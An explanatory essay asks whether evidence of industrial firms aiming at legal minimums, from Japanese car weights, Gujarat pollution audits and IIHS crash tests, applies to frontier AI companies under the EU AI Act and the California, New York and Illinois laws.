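# How far evidence that industrial firms aim at the legal minimum applies to frontier AI companies

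## The claim about legal minimums and the rules frontier AI companies now face

Safety and environmental laws usually set minimum standards, or floors, which are the least a regulated firm must do. For example, a power plant may release no more than a stated amount of a pollutant, and a new car must protect a crash-test dummy to a stated degree. Some firms do more than the law requires, which is called over-compliance. Others choose a level of effort because it is the legal minimum, which is called floor-targeting.

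Since August 2025, minimum standards have also applied to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among them. One worry is that these companies will aim for the legal minimum, so that laws meant to raise safety end up limiting it.

### Laggards rising and leaders sinking

When companies aim at a legal minimum, the overall standard of care can rise or fall, and an argument about AI rules goes wrong if it confuses the two. Suppose someone could score how carefully three AI companies test a model before release, and the scores are 2, 6 and 10. A new law then sets the minimum at 4. If the lowest-scoring company rises to 4 and the other two don't change, the public benefits, even though that company did only what the law required. If the other two also drop to 4 because they now consider the legal minimum enough,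 the average falls from 6 to 4.

A rule can be worse than no rule only if it leads the most careful companies to do less. Even then, the result depends on where the danger comes from. If the most careless company is the likeliest source of a disaster, the public may still be safer, because the rule has doubled that company's score. If the danger lies mostly in the most capable models, and the most careful company builds them, that company's drop from 10 to 4 is a heavy loss.

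Researchers who study regulated industries look for bunching, an unusually large number of firms or products just on the lawful side of a threshold. Bunching alone doesn't show whether firms improved to meet the legal minimum or had exceeded it and cut back. To tell which, a researcher has to know what the firms did before the rule, or what similar firms do without one.

### Who uses the argument about AI

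In AI policy, the claim matters most for red lines, which are fixed limits on what a model may do or how dangerous a released model may be. A company that knows where the line is can build right up to it and treat everything short of it as allowed. Opponents of regulation can use this argument to conclude that a company's own judgment protects the public better than a line does. Supporters of strict rules can use it against lax ones, arguing that a low legal minimum gives careful companies permission to relax.

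California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter bill on frontier AI. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He was concerned about what the public would believe and about smaller models the bill didn't cover, not about large companies cutting back.

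Legislators in California and New York expected their laws to bring lagging developers up to a higher standard. SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto, opens with sixteen findings, reproduced in AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). According to one of them, the major developers already publish safety frameworks (policies on how a company tests for and limits catastrophic risk from its models), but not all of them report enough to protect the public. The law's remedy is mandatory reporting. The New York legislature adopted nearly the same finding. None of California's findings mentions the risk that the leading developers might lower their standards. Yet the last one acknowledges that collective safety will also depend on developers taking care in proportion to the risks. A transparency law does not itself compel that care, and it would be lost if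 the leaders lowered their standards.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, compares AI rules up to June 2026 and was published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It discusses Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Caroli and Mehta argue that only a binding rule can guarantee such restraint, since no authority could have compelled Anthropic's decision and another company might have decided otherwise. Someone who thinks legal minimums lead the most careful companies to do less would answer that Anthropic's restraint was over-compliance, and that a legal line might have made it rarer. Neither side has evidence on this point, because no frontier developer has yet worked under a binding outside limit on release.

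Both sides draw on evidence from other industries because the laws on frontier AI are so new. California's law took effect in January 2026, the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect. By contrast, there are decades of records on pollution limits, fuel-economy rules and crash tests.

### What the laws require

The EU AI Act places duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever its headquarters. The baseline duties, in Article 53, are mainly to provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most powerful general-purpose models. Their providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A model enters this class when its training takes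 at least 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations) or when the European Commission's AI Office designates it.

These duties took effect in stages, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models released from 2 August 2025 had to comply at once, and older ones have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

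Articles 53 and 55 are broadly worded, and the Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that adheres to the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright some other way.

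The safety chapter requires signatories to write a framework before release, define tiers of risk, leave safety margins for errors in testing, and proceed with release only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of completing it. They must also use outside evaluators, though CSIS notes that a company may do without them if its model resembles one already known to be safe or if it can't find adequate experts.

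The United States has no equivalent federal statute. An executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme under which companies can give the government access to models before release. Three states have passed their own laws. In California, Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and most of it has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose registration duty starts on 1 January 2027 and whose main duties start on 1 January 2028.

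The three laws share most of their wording. They define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have more duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The table draws on the side-by-side comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and on the statutes.

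| Law | Covers | Companies must publish or report | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 (duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models; heaviest duties from 10^25 operations or by designation | Technical documentation and a copyright policy; for models with systemic risk, also serious incidents. Code signatories send a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office | AI Office | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
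| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework; report with each model; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also a disclosure statement with ownership details every two years | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
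| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028) | Same as California | As in New York, but the disclosure statement is annual; also a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Independent auditor every year; state emergency agency; attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The number of companies the state laws cover is less certain than the table suggests. CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, which puts them in the EU's heavy class but below the states' threshold. The count for the states is probably too low, because their laws include computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run, and because a company becomes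 a frontier developer when it starts a large enough run, before any model is on sale.

A company that sells one model nationwide has to comply with all three states' laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard.

For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, while a single violation in California costs at most $1 million, or 0.005% of turnover. Fines for repeated violations would add up, but a company of that size could afford a great many of them. New York's first version of the RAISE Act set the maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

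### A floor made of plans and reports

None of the four laws sets a numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be. The 10^25, 10^26 and $500 million thresholds determine which models and companies fall under the heavier duties. The states use fifty people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage, to define a catastrophic risk. The figures in hours and days are deadlines.

SB 53 and the Code of Practice let companies set their own risk criteria. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds, the levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. The Code of Practice is more demanding because a signatory has to justify its risk tiers and stop when it finds a risk unacceptable, but the signatory still writes the criteria. Scholars call this management-based regulation, in which the law requires a firm to write and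 follow its own risk plan instead of meeting an outside limit.

Earlier proposals were stricter. SB 1047 would have required the ability to shut a model down completely, safety protocols before training began, and annual audits. An early RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this ban with California's lighter approach. New York dropped the ban before its law was final. According to CSIS, such clauses disappeared because of industry opposition and a concern that they were too prescriptive, and the bills that passed were modest and mirrored industry practice.

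If the law mostly writes down what the leading companies were already doing, they comply from the first day and can legally drop any precautions beyond it. It is less clear how much they could cut back. Caroli and Mehta cite a rating by SaferAI, a group that grades companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 34%. By that measure, even the leaders have little to cut. The companies behind them have plenty of room to improve. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities that could help with large-scale harm such as bioterrorism.

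Sinking to the legal minimum would also look unusual under laws of this kind, because a frontier developer can do it by writing a less demanding plan, whereas a car maker does it by building a weaker car that still passes the test. New York's attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer breaks its own framework, so an ambitious promise carries a legal risk that a vague one does not. But a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so competitors, journalists and staff can see any weakening of its commitments. Whether companies have weakened their plans since these laws took effect has to be checked against the compliance record.

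Illinois comes closest to outside verification. Its auditor must be financially independent of the developer, sees the unredacted documents, and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets this as a shift from describing safety processes to proving they work as intended. But the audit measures the company against the statute and the company's own framework, so a developer that faithfully follows lax thresholds could receive a clean report.

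Under California's SB 53, reporting at or above the level of industry best practice is "encouraged, but not required", so the legislature did not make best practice the legal minimum for developers' reporting.

### When evidence from another industry transfers

A finding about one industry applies to another if the mechanism behind it, and the conditions that mechanism depends on, are present in both. A factory might clean its smoke to just below the legal limit. It can do so because its managers can meter the pollutant leaving the chimney, and they have reason to stop there because each further reduction costs money and no customer pays more for cleaner smoke. If all of that were true of a frontier developer, the factory's behaviour would be a fair guide to the developer's. If the developer has no meter, or if its customers and engineers reward extra safety, the finding is still sound evidence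 about factories but no longer supports the same conclusion about AI.

The full mechanism depends on six conditions, and some may hold for AI while others fail. Chemical plants and AI companies both handle dangerous things under government supervision, but that similarity doesn't show whether an AI company can determine the legal minimum precisely enough to aim at it.

The same test applies to findings of over-compliance. Factories may keep well below a limit because their emissions fluctuate and a bad day would bring a fine. If so, anyone who expects the same margin from AI companies has to show that they also face an outside limit they might cross by accident, and a penalty large enough to make them keep away from it.

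## Why a company would stop at the minimum

The reasoning behind floor-targeting fits into a small cost model. A firm chooses how much effort to put into safety, written *s*. Each unit of effort earns the firm an amount *b*, because some customers pay more for a safer product, some engineers prefer a careful employer, and fewer accidents mean fewer lawsuits. The effort costs *s*²/2, so every further unit costs more than the last, as it would for a firm that takes the cheap precautions first. Without any law, the firm's net gain is

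*b* × *s* − *s*²/2

and it is largest when *s* equals *b*. The next unit of effort costs *s* and earns *b*, so the firm carries on until the two match. A firm with *b* = 0.6 therefore chooses an effort of 0.6, and a firm with *b* = 1.5 chooses 1.5. The units are arbitrary, and only the comparisons matter.

### What a penalty does to a careless firm

Suppose a law sets a floor, *m*, at 1, and a firm below it incurs a penalty, *P*. *P* is everything the firm expects to lose by breaking the law: the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, plus legal costs and bad publicity.

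The firm with *b* = 0.6 has two sensible options. If it stays at 0.6, it gains 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18, less the penalty *P*. If it rises to 1, it gains 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Compliance costs it 0.08, so it complies when *P* exceeds 0.08. It then stops at exactly 1, because going higher would not reduce the penalty further and each extra unit would cost more than it earns.

For any firm that starts below the line, the cost of complying is (*m* − *b*)²/2, so a firm twice as far from the line pays four times as much to reach it. In an example with the line at *m* = 1 and a penalty of 0.08, a hundred firms have values of *b* spread evenly from 0 to 2. The fifty with *b* above 1 already comply. The twenty with *b* between 0.6 and 1 move up to the line. The other thirty don't move, because the penalty is cheaper than complying. A weak penalty therefore improves the mildly careless firms but not the worst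 ones, which is a poor result if the worst ones cause most of the harm.

### When a careful firm sinks

The firm with *b* = 1.5 gains 1.125 at its preferred effort and would gain only 1.0 at the legal minimum. The penalty doesn't affect its decision, because it would exceed the minimum anyway. So costs and fines alone don't imply that companies will drop to a legal minimum once they have one. A careful firm would cut back only if something reduced *b*.

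Economists call it crowding out when a legal minimum weakens a firm's other reasons for care. If the new law cuts this firm's *b* from 1.5 to 1.2, the firm chooses 1.2, which is less careful than before but still above the floor. If *b* falls to 1 or less, the firm chooses exactly 1, provided the penalty is large enough. At *b* = 0.7, for example, the penalty has to exceed 0.045. A firm that has lost most of its own reasons for care would take even less care without the floor.

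Liability is the easiest part of *b* for a law to change. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages useful business. They propose that regulators set safety standards and that compliance should sometimes pre-empt liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalties. They count the reduced legal risk as a benefit, which it may be for many industries. But suppose that 0.6 of the careful firm's 1.5 came from avoiding lawsuits. With full pre-emption, the extra care no longer gives any legal protection, so *b* falls to 0.9 and the firm stops at 1. If compliance removes only half of the liability, *b* is 1.2 and the firm stays above the floor. The legal effect of compliance could therefore matter more to the leading firms than the height of the floor.

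Customers could have a similar effect if they accept legal compliance as sufficient proof of safety, because a firm at 1.5 could then no longer charge more than a firm at 1. But a law that makes firms publish comparable information can increase *b* by letting buyers see which firm is safer. The state laws on frontier AI mostly require firms to publish information, so they could raise or lower *b*.

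Staff who took care because they thought it right may start to treat safety as the compliance department's job. Most of the evidence on this kind of crowding out comes from individuals and households, and the results conflict. There is much less evidence on firms, and applying results about villagers or householders to a company with a legal department needs some argument.

The cost model also treats each firm in isolation, although one firm's reasons for care can depend on what another does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a game between a regulator, the creators of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In this game, a weak minimum standard for the specialists alone can reduce safety. Suitable standards for both groups can lead to greater safety and better performance than regulating neither group or only one, because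 the rules let both groups commit to a level of effort. This is theory without data, but it describes a second way a low minimum could reduce safety, one that doesn't require anyone's motives to weaken.

### Measurement error and the safety margin

So far the firm has hit whatever level it chose. Suppose instead that a test can score it up to 0.2 above or below its true effort, with every error in that range equally likely, and that the penalty is 0.3. If the firm with *b* = 0.6 aims at the legal minimum of 1, it fails the test half the time, and its expected gain drops from 0.10 to −0.05. If it ignores the law, its gain is −0.12. Its best choice is to aim at 1.2, where it never fails and its gain is zero.

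A firm that aims 20% above the minimum to keep a margin against bad luck cares about safety exactly as much as before, though an observer might call it a leader. Both this firm and the genuinely careful firm at 1.5 over-comply, but they would respond differently to a better test. If the test's errors never exceeded 0.05, the first firm would aim at 1.05 and the careful firm would stay at 1.5.

The margin can also lead firms that already met the standard to aim higher. A firm with *b* = 1.1 would choose 1.1 without a law, but at that level it would fail this test a quarter of the time, so it too aims at 1.2.

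### Six conditions for floor-targeting

The model now includes most of the six conditions needed for a company to aim at the legal minimum and stop there.

1. **Extra effort is costly.** A precaution that pays for itself, for instance by preventing expensive breakdowns, gives a firm no reason to stop at the line.
2. **The line is clear in advance.** A firm can aim only at a floor that it knows when it chooses its effort.
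3. **The firm can control its result precisely.** A firm with a noisy test, or with equipment that comes only in large sizes, will land some way from the line.
4. **Exceeding the line earns little.** In the model, *b* is below *m*.
5. **The authority checks the line and little else.** If an inspector can also punish general carelessness, reaching the line doesn't end the risk of a penalty.
6. **The line stays put, or rises when firms beat it.** If it rises on a published schedule whatever firms do, a firm may sensibly build ahead of it.

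A missing condition doesn't always make firms safer. For example, if the legal line is unclear, the firm with *b* = 0.6 might think a court is equally likely to read the law as requiring 0.8 or 1.2. With a penalty of 0.5, it chooses 1.2 to be safe. With a penalty of 0.2, it does better to choose 0.8 and risk a violation. The average of the two possible floors is 1 in both cases, so whether vagueness leads the firm to take extra care or to gamble depends on the size of the penalty.

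### Effort moves to what the authority checks

Safety usually involves several kinds of work, and a regulator usually measures only some of them. Suppose a firm divides its work between a checked task, such as passing a standard test, and an unchecked one, such as looking for hazards that the test doesn't cover. The same staff do both, so more of one makes the other costlier. If the two efforts are *s* and *u*, let the total cost be (*s*² + *u*²)/2 + *su*/2, and let each task earn the firm 0.6 per unit. Without a law, the firm puts 0.4 into each. If the law requires *s* to be at least 1 and the penalty for falling short is above 0.135, the firm raises *s* to 1 and cuts *u* by three quarters, to 0.1. Total effort rises from 0.8 to 1.1, but whether the public is safer depends on which task prevented more accidents.

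Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the general theory of this problem for employers and workers. A piece rate, which pays a worker for each item produced, can lead workers to neglect the machine that makes the items. They also discuss school tests, and mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her students to improve her own rating. One of their remedies is to divide the jobs, so that someone else looks after the machine and the piece rate no longer draws effort away from its care. A regulated company could similarly separate its compliance staff from the staff who look for hazards, though both teams would still draw on one budget.

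### The ratchet effect

Many regulators set the next target based on how firms did against the last one. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this an almost universal feature of economic planning and analysed the dilemma it creates for a firm, which earns more by doing well today but then faces a harder target. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, gives the classic case of Soviet factories, where a manager who met or exceeded the plan got a higher one for later years and so had a reason not to exceed it.

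In a two-year version of the cost model, the firm with *b* = 1.5 expects its *b* to fall to 1 next year, perhaps because an important customer is leaving. If the law stayed as it was, the firm would choose 1.5 this year and 1 the next. If instead next year's floor will equal this year's performance, with a penalty too large to ignore, any extra effort this year becomes compulsory next year. The firm then does best by choosing 1.25 in both years, so under the ratchet the public gets a quarter-unit less care this year and a quarter-unit more next year.

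In Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole's *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983), the firm generally knows more than the planner about what it can achieve. A good result reveals some of that knowledge, so a firm that expects the planner to act on it may prefer a mediocre result.

The evidence is more mixed than the theory suggests. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which employers could respond to high output by raising requirements or cutting pay. Workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market but almost not at all when there was, presumably because a worker who could go elsewhere had less to fear from revealing ability. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that companies did raise managers' targets after good performance. But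 managers who had performed well found their next targets easier on average, apparently because the targets had risen by less than the managers' ability, and the study rejects the ratchet hypothesis. A rising requirement therefore discourages effort only if it rises by enough to hurt the firms that exceed it.

When Japan's government prepares a new fuel-economy standard for cars, it takes the most efficient conventional car in each weight class and sets the standard a certain percentage above it. TransportPolicy.net's *Japan* describes the same approach for heavy trucks and buses, whose targets used the best vehicles of 2002 as a baseline. The maker of the best car therefore raises the next standard for itself, but also for all its rivals, and that might well be worth it.

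### How economists measure bunching

If firms aim at the legal minimum, they should cluster there. Henrik Kleven's review *Bunching* (2016) describes how economists came to use this kind of clustering for measurement, first for taxes and later for regulation and other fields. They distinguish two kinds of threshold. At a kink, the slope of the payoff changes, as when a higher tax rate applies to each further dollar of income. At a notch, the payoff itself jumps. A legal minimum with a fixed penalty is a notch, since a firm at 0.99 pays all of *P* and a firm at 1 pays nothing.

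A notch should produce the pattern in the hundred firms above, with twenty at exactly 1 and none between 0.6 and 1. Real data are messier. Taxpayers' bunching usually spreads out around the threshold, and *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the standard estimate still recovers their true response. Firms also differ in the penalties they expect, so the empty stretch below a line would have blurred edges even if every firm could control its result perfectly.

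To measure a cluster, a researcher has to know how many firms would have been there anyway. The usual procedure is:

- Sort the firms or products into narrow bins and count each bin.
- Leave out the bins around the threshold and fit a smooth curve through the rest.
- Read off the height of the curve at the threshold, which is the estimate of what the count would have been without the rule.
- Subtract that from the real count. The difference is the excess, or bunching.

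In the World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, Pierre Bachas, Florence Kondylis and John Loeser write that the procedure assumes that firms move in only one direction and not far, and that the curve was smooth before the rule. They consider smoothness the stronger assumption because nobody observes the curve without the rule, so the researcher has to supply its shape. Hsu's lecture slides, also called *Bunching* (2020), add that a second policy with the same threshold can produce its own bump.

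The procedure assumes that movement is one-way, which is a serious obstacle to studying safety floors. People near a tax threshold have a reason to move in only one direction. With a safety floor, firms below it may improve while firms above it cut back on safety, and the procedure counts the two groups together.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Ito and Sallee's *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018) applies the method to Japanese cars, and their 2014 working paper contains the detailed estimates. Japan's fuel-economy standard falls in steps as a car's weight rises. Until 2008, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a 1,510 kg car and 10.5 for a 1,520 kg car. A company had to meet the sales-weighted average of its cars' targets and couldn't buy credits from a competitor. Adding ten kilograms to a car just below a step therefore lowered the average that the company's whole fleet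 had to meet.

Ito and Sallee had records of every new car on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the cars by weight into 10 kg bins and found more than twice as many at each step as in the neighbouring bins. They fitted their curve without the bins at the steps, then adjusted it to account for where the extra cars came from. They assumed that each came from the weight class just below, which is cautious, since a maker might have added enough weight to cross two steps.

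At 1,520 kg there were 3.75 times as many cars as the curve predicted, an excess of about 285, and those cars had gained an average of 115 kg. At 2,020 kg the ratio was 8.5. Over the whole market, makers had added weight to an estimated 10% of cars, by an average of 110 kg, roughly a tenth of a car's weight.

The best reason to trust the result is that the clusters moved to the new weight steps when the government introduced a schedule with more and narrower steps in 2009. If a cluster had merely reflected a popular size of car, it would have stayed at the old weight. However, a subsidy could also have caused the later clusters. The government introduced it at the same time, with the same weight steps, for individual models that met the new standard.

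Heavier cars burn more fuel, so the response worked against the purpose of the rule. They are also more dangerous to pedestrians and to people in other cars. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate, only to indicate scale, that the added weight cost about $1 billion a year and that each year's new cars would cause 103 additional deaths over their lifetimes.

These companies met several of the conditions almost perfectly. The steps were public and exact, and engineers could set a car's weight to within 10 kg. But the bunching was in weight, which determines how strict the target is, and not in fuel economy. The study is therefore evidence that companies chose easier targets, and much weaker evidence on whether they then did no more than meet them. It also doesn't show leading companies falling back to the minimum. The fitted curve used for comparison represents a single flat standard of equal strictness,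 not a Japan without fuel-economy rules. For frontier AI, the nearest parallel would be a company that kept a training run just under 10^26 operations to avoid the heavier duties.

Under the 2009 subsidy, buyers of a model that met the new standard received about $1,000, and models 10% or 20% better than the standard qualified for larger benefits. Such rewards make it worthwhile for companies to exceed a minimum, although each tier also gives them a new threshold to aim at.

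### Signs in the data and their rival explanations

A search for firms that aim at the legal minimum can miss them. A firm that keeps a margin to allow for a noisy test won't sit exactly at the minimum, so an absence of clustering there doesn't prove that firms are ignoring it. For frontier AI, the minimum consists of plans and reports, so there may be no number to cluster around. A company at the minimum would write the document that the statute requires and little more, so its text might follow the statute closely.

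The opposite mistake is to see floor-targeting in a pattern with another cause. Each sign in the table has at least one innocent explanation.

| Sign of floor-targeting | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Firms or products cluster at the line | The legislature put the line where most firms already were, or another rule or a customer requirement uses the same threshold | Results from before the rule; whether the cluster follows the line when the line moves |
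| Leaders fall towards the line | Competition or falling revenue forced cuts, or experience proved a precaution useless | Whether the fall began with the law; whether similar firms outside the law also fell; whether the leaders stopped at the line |
| Effort moves to whatever the authority checks | The authority chose to check the most important hazards, and firms learned from it | Staff, spending and accident rates in the areas that nobody checks |
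| Documents copy the wording of the statute | Lawyers repeat legal terms to avoid ambiguity and to help the regulator find each item | Whether earlier documents promised more; whether the company's practice changed along with the text |

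## What studies of industrial regulation found

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories' pollution reports clustered just below the legal limit, as would be expected if factories aimed for the legal minimum, but their actual emissions did not. Economists could show the difference only by having the pollution measured a second time. Anyone who judges companies by the documents they file could be misled in the same way.

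### Factories that met the limit on paper

Since 1996, a court order has required Gujarat's more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. A private auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures what comes out of its chimneys and drains, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The court foresaw some of the problems this might cause, so an audit firm may not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose the right to work as an auditor.

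In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the Board to test a different audit system in an experiment on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, had reformed audits for two years. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, and towards the end of the experiment the engineers took unannounced readings at a sample of those plants too.

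Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 73% of plants emitted between 75% and 100% of the limit for airborne particles, and that 7% exceeded it. The engineers found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all the pollutants in the study, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made figures up. The audit figures clustered near the limit, but the engineers found that true emissions did not. True emissions would also have been near the limit if plants had spent just enough on pollution control to stay legal, or if the Board had set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. Audit prices also support the conclusion. A plant paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors probably never took the full set of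 samples, and an auditor with no sample needed a number that wouldn't attract attention. Some very clean plants also seem to have been given figures near the limit, perhaps because an unusually low figure would have needed real measurements to support it.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen them, so the audit arrangement mattered more than the auditors' character. Auditors in the reformed group were still not entirely honest, placing 39% of plants in the band just under the particle limit, where the engineers found 14%.

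Plants in the reformed group also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Even large cuts may not bring the dirtiest plants within the limit, since a plant at six times the limit that halves its pollution is still at three times the limit.

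The Board's penalties account for this pattern. When its inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, it took its harshest steps, such as a closure warning or cutting off the electricity, in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. The cost model assumes a single fixed penalty, so it predicts that the worst polluters won't cut their pollution. In Gujarat they were the ones that did, because the expected penalty rose steeply with the size of the violation. In effect, the plants faced a second, unwritten limit far above the legal one, which gave the dirtiest plants a reason to pollute less.

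The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence of false reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated fall, which shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings. They think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. Because they introduced the reform as one package, they can't say for certain which part had the most effect, although reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began.

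J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the Board acted on the results in 2015 by issuing new guidelines that require auditors to be assigned at random. The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network.

The closest parallel in AI law is Illinois's future audit, which also relies on a financially independent auditor. The Gujarat experiment combined independent pay with random assignment and repeated measurements. The economists doubt that better pay alone would have changed much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can simply keep the extra money.

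### Cars strengthened on the side that hit the barrier

Auditors in Gujarat reported numbers without doing the work needed to obtain them. Carmakers that faced a new crash test in the United States did improve their cars, but several improved only the part that the test covered.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, rates how well new cars protect the people inside. Its ratings have no legal force, but ignoring them can hurt a carmaker's sales and reputation. In 2012 it added the small overlap test, in which a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with the outer quarter of its front on the driver's side. Such a crash misses most of the structure that normally absorbs an impact. At first, about 10% of the vehicles tested earned the top rating, "good", and 40% were rated "poor". Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers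 changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that all had a good rating for protecting the driver in the same crash. On the passenger's side, one would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, the Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open.

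When the engineers removed the bumper covers, only the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on their two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also gave way much more on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side alone. The other three of the seven vehicles held up about equally on both sides. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, the technical paper on these tests, Mueller and Nolan (2016) attribute the difference in ratings mainly to the deeper intrusion into the passenger's side.

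Some of the difference between the two sides has an innocent explanation. IIHS tests the driver's side because every car has a driver and many have no passenger. Its chief research officer, David Zuby, said that the institute had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. The mountings for the steering wheel and pedals also brace that side of any car. The tests also don't show that passengers had become less safe, because IIHS offered no earlier passenger-side results for comparison. In the cost model with a checked and an unchecked task, the firm cuts back on the unchecked one. The crash tests support only the weaker claim that the unchecked work fails to keep up.

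But another pair of crashes is hard to explain by sensible priorities alone. The engineers also ran an older test, which overlaps 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side, and the RAV4 did about as well as it had on the driver's side. Becky Mueller, who led the study, explained that many models are sold worldwide and have to pass this test in countries where the driver sits on the right. So Toyota had built the car to protect both sides about equally in the crash that was tested on both, but not in the small overlap crash, which only one institute tested, and only on one side.

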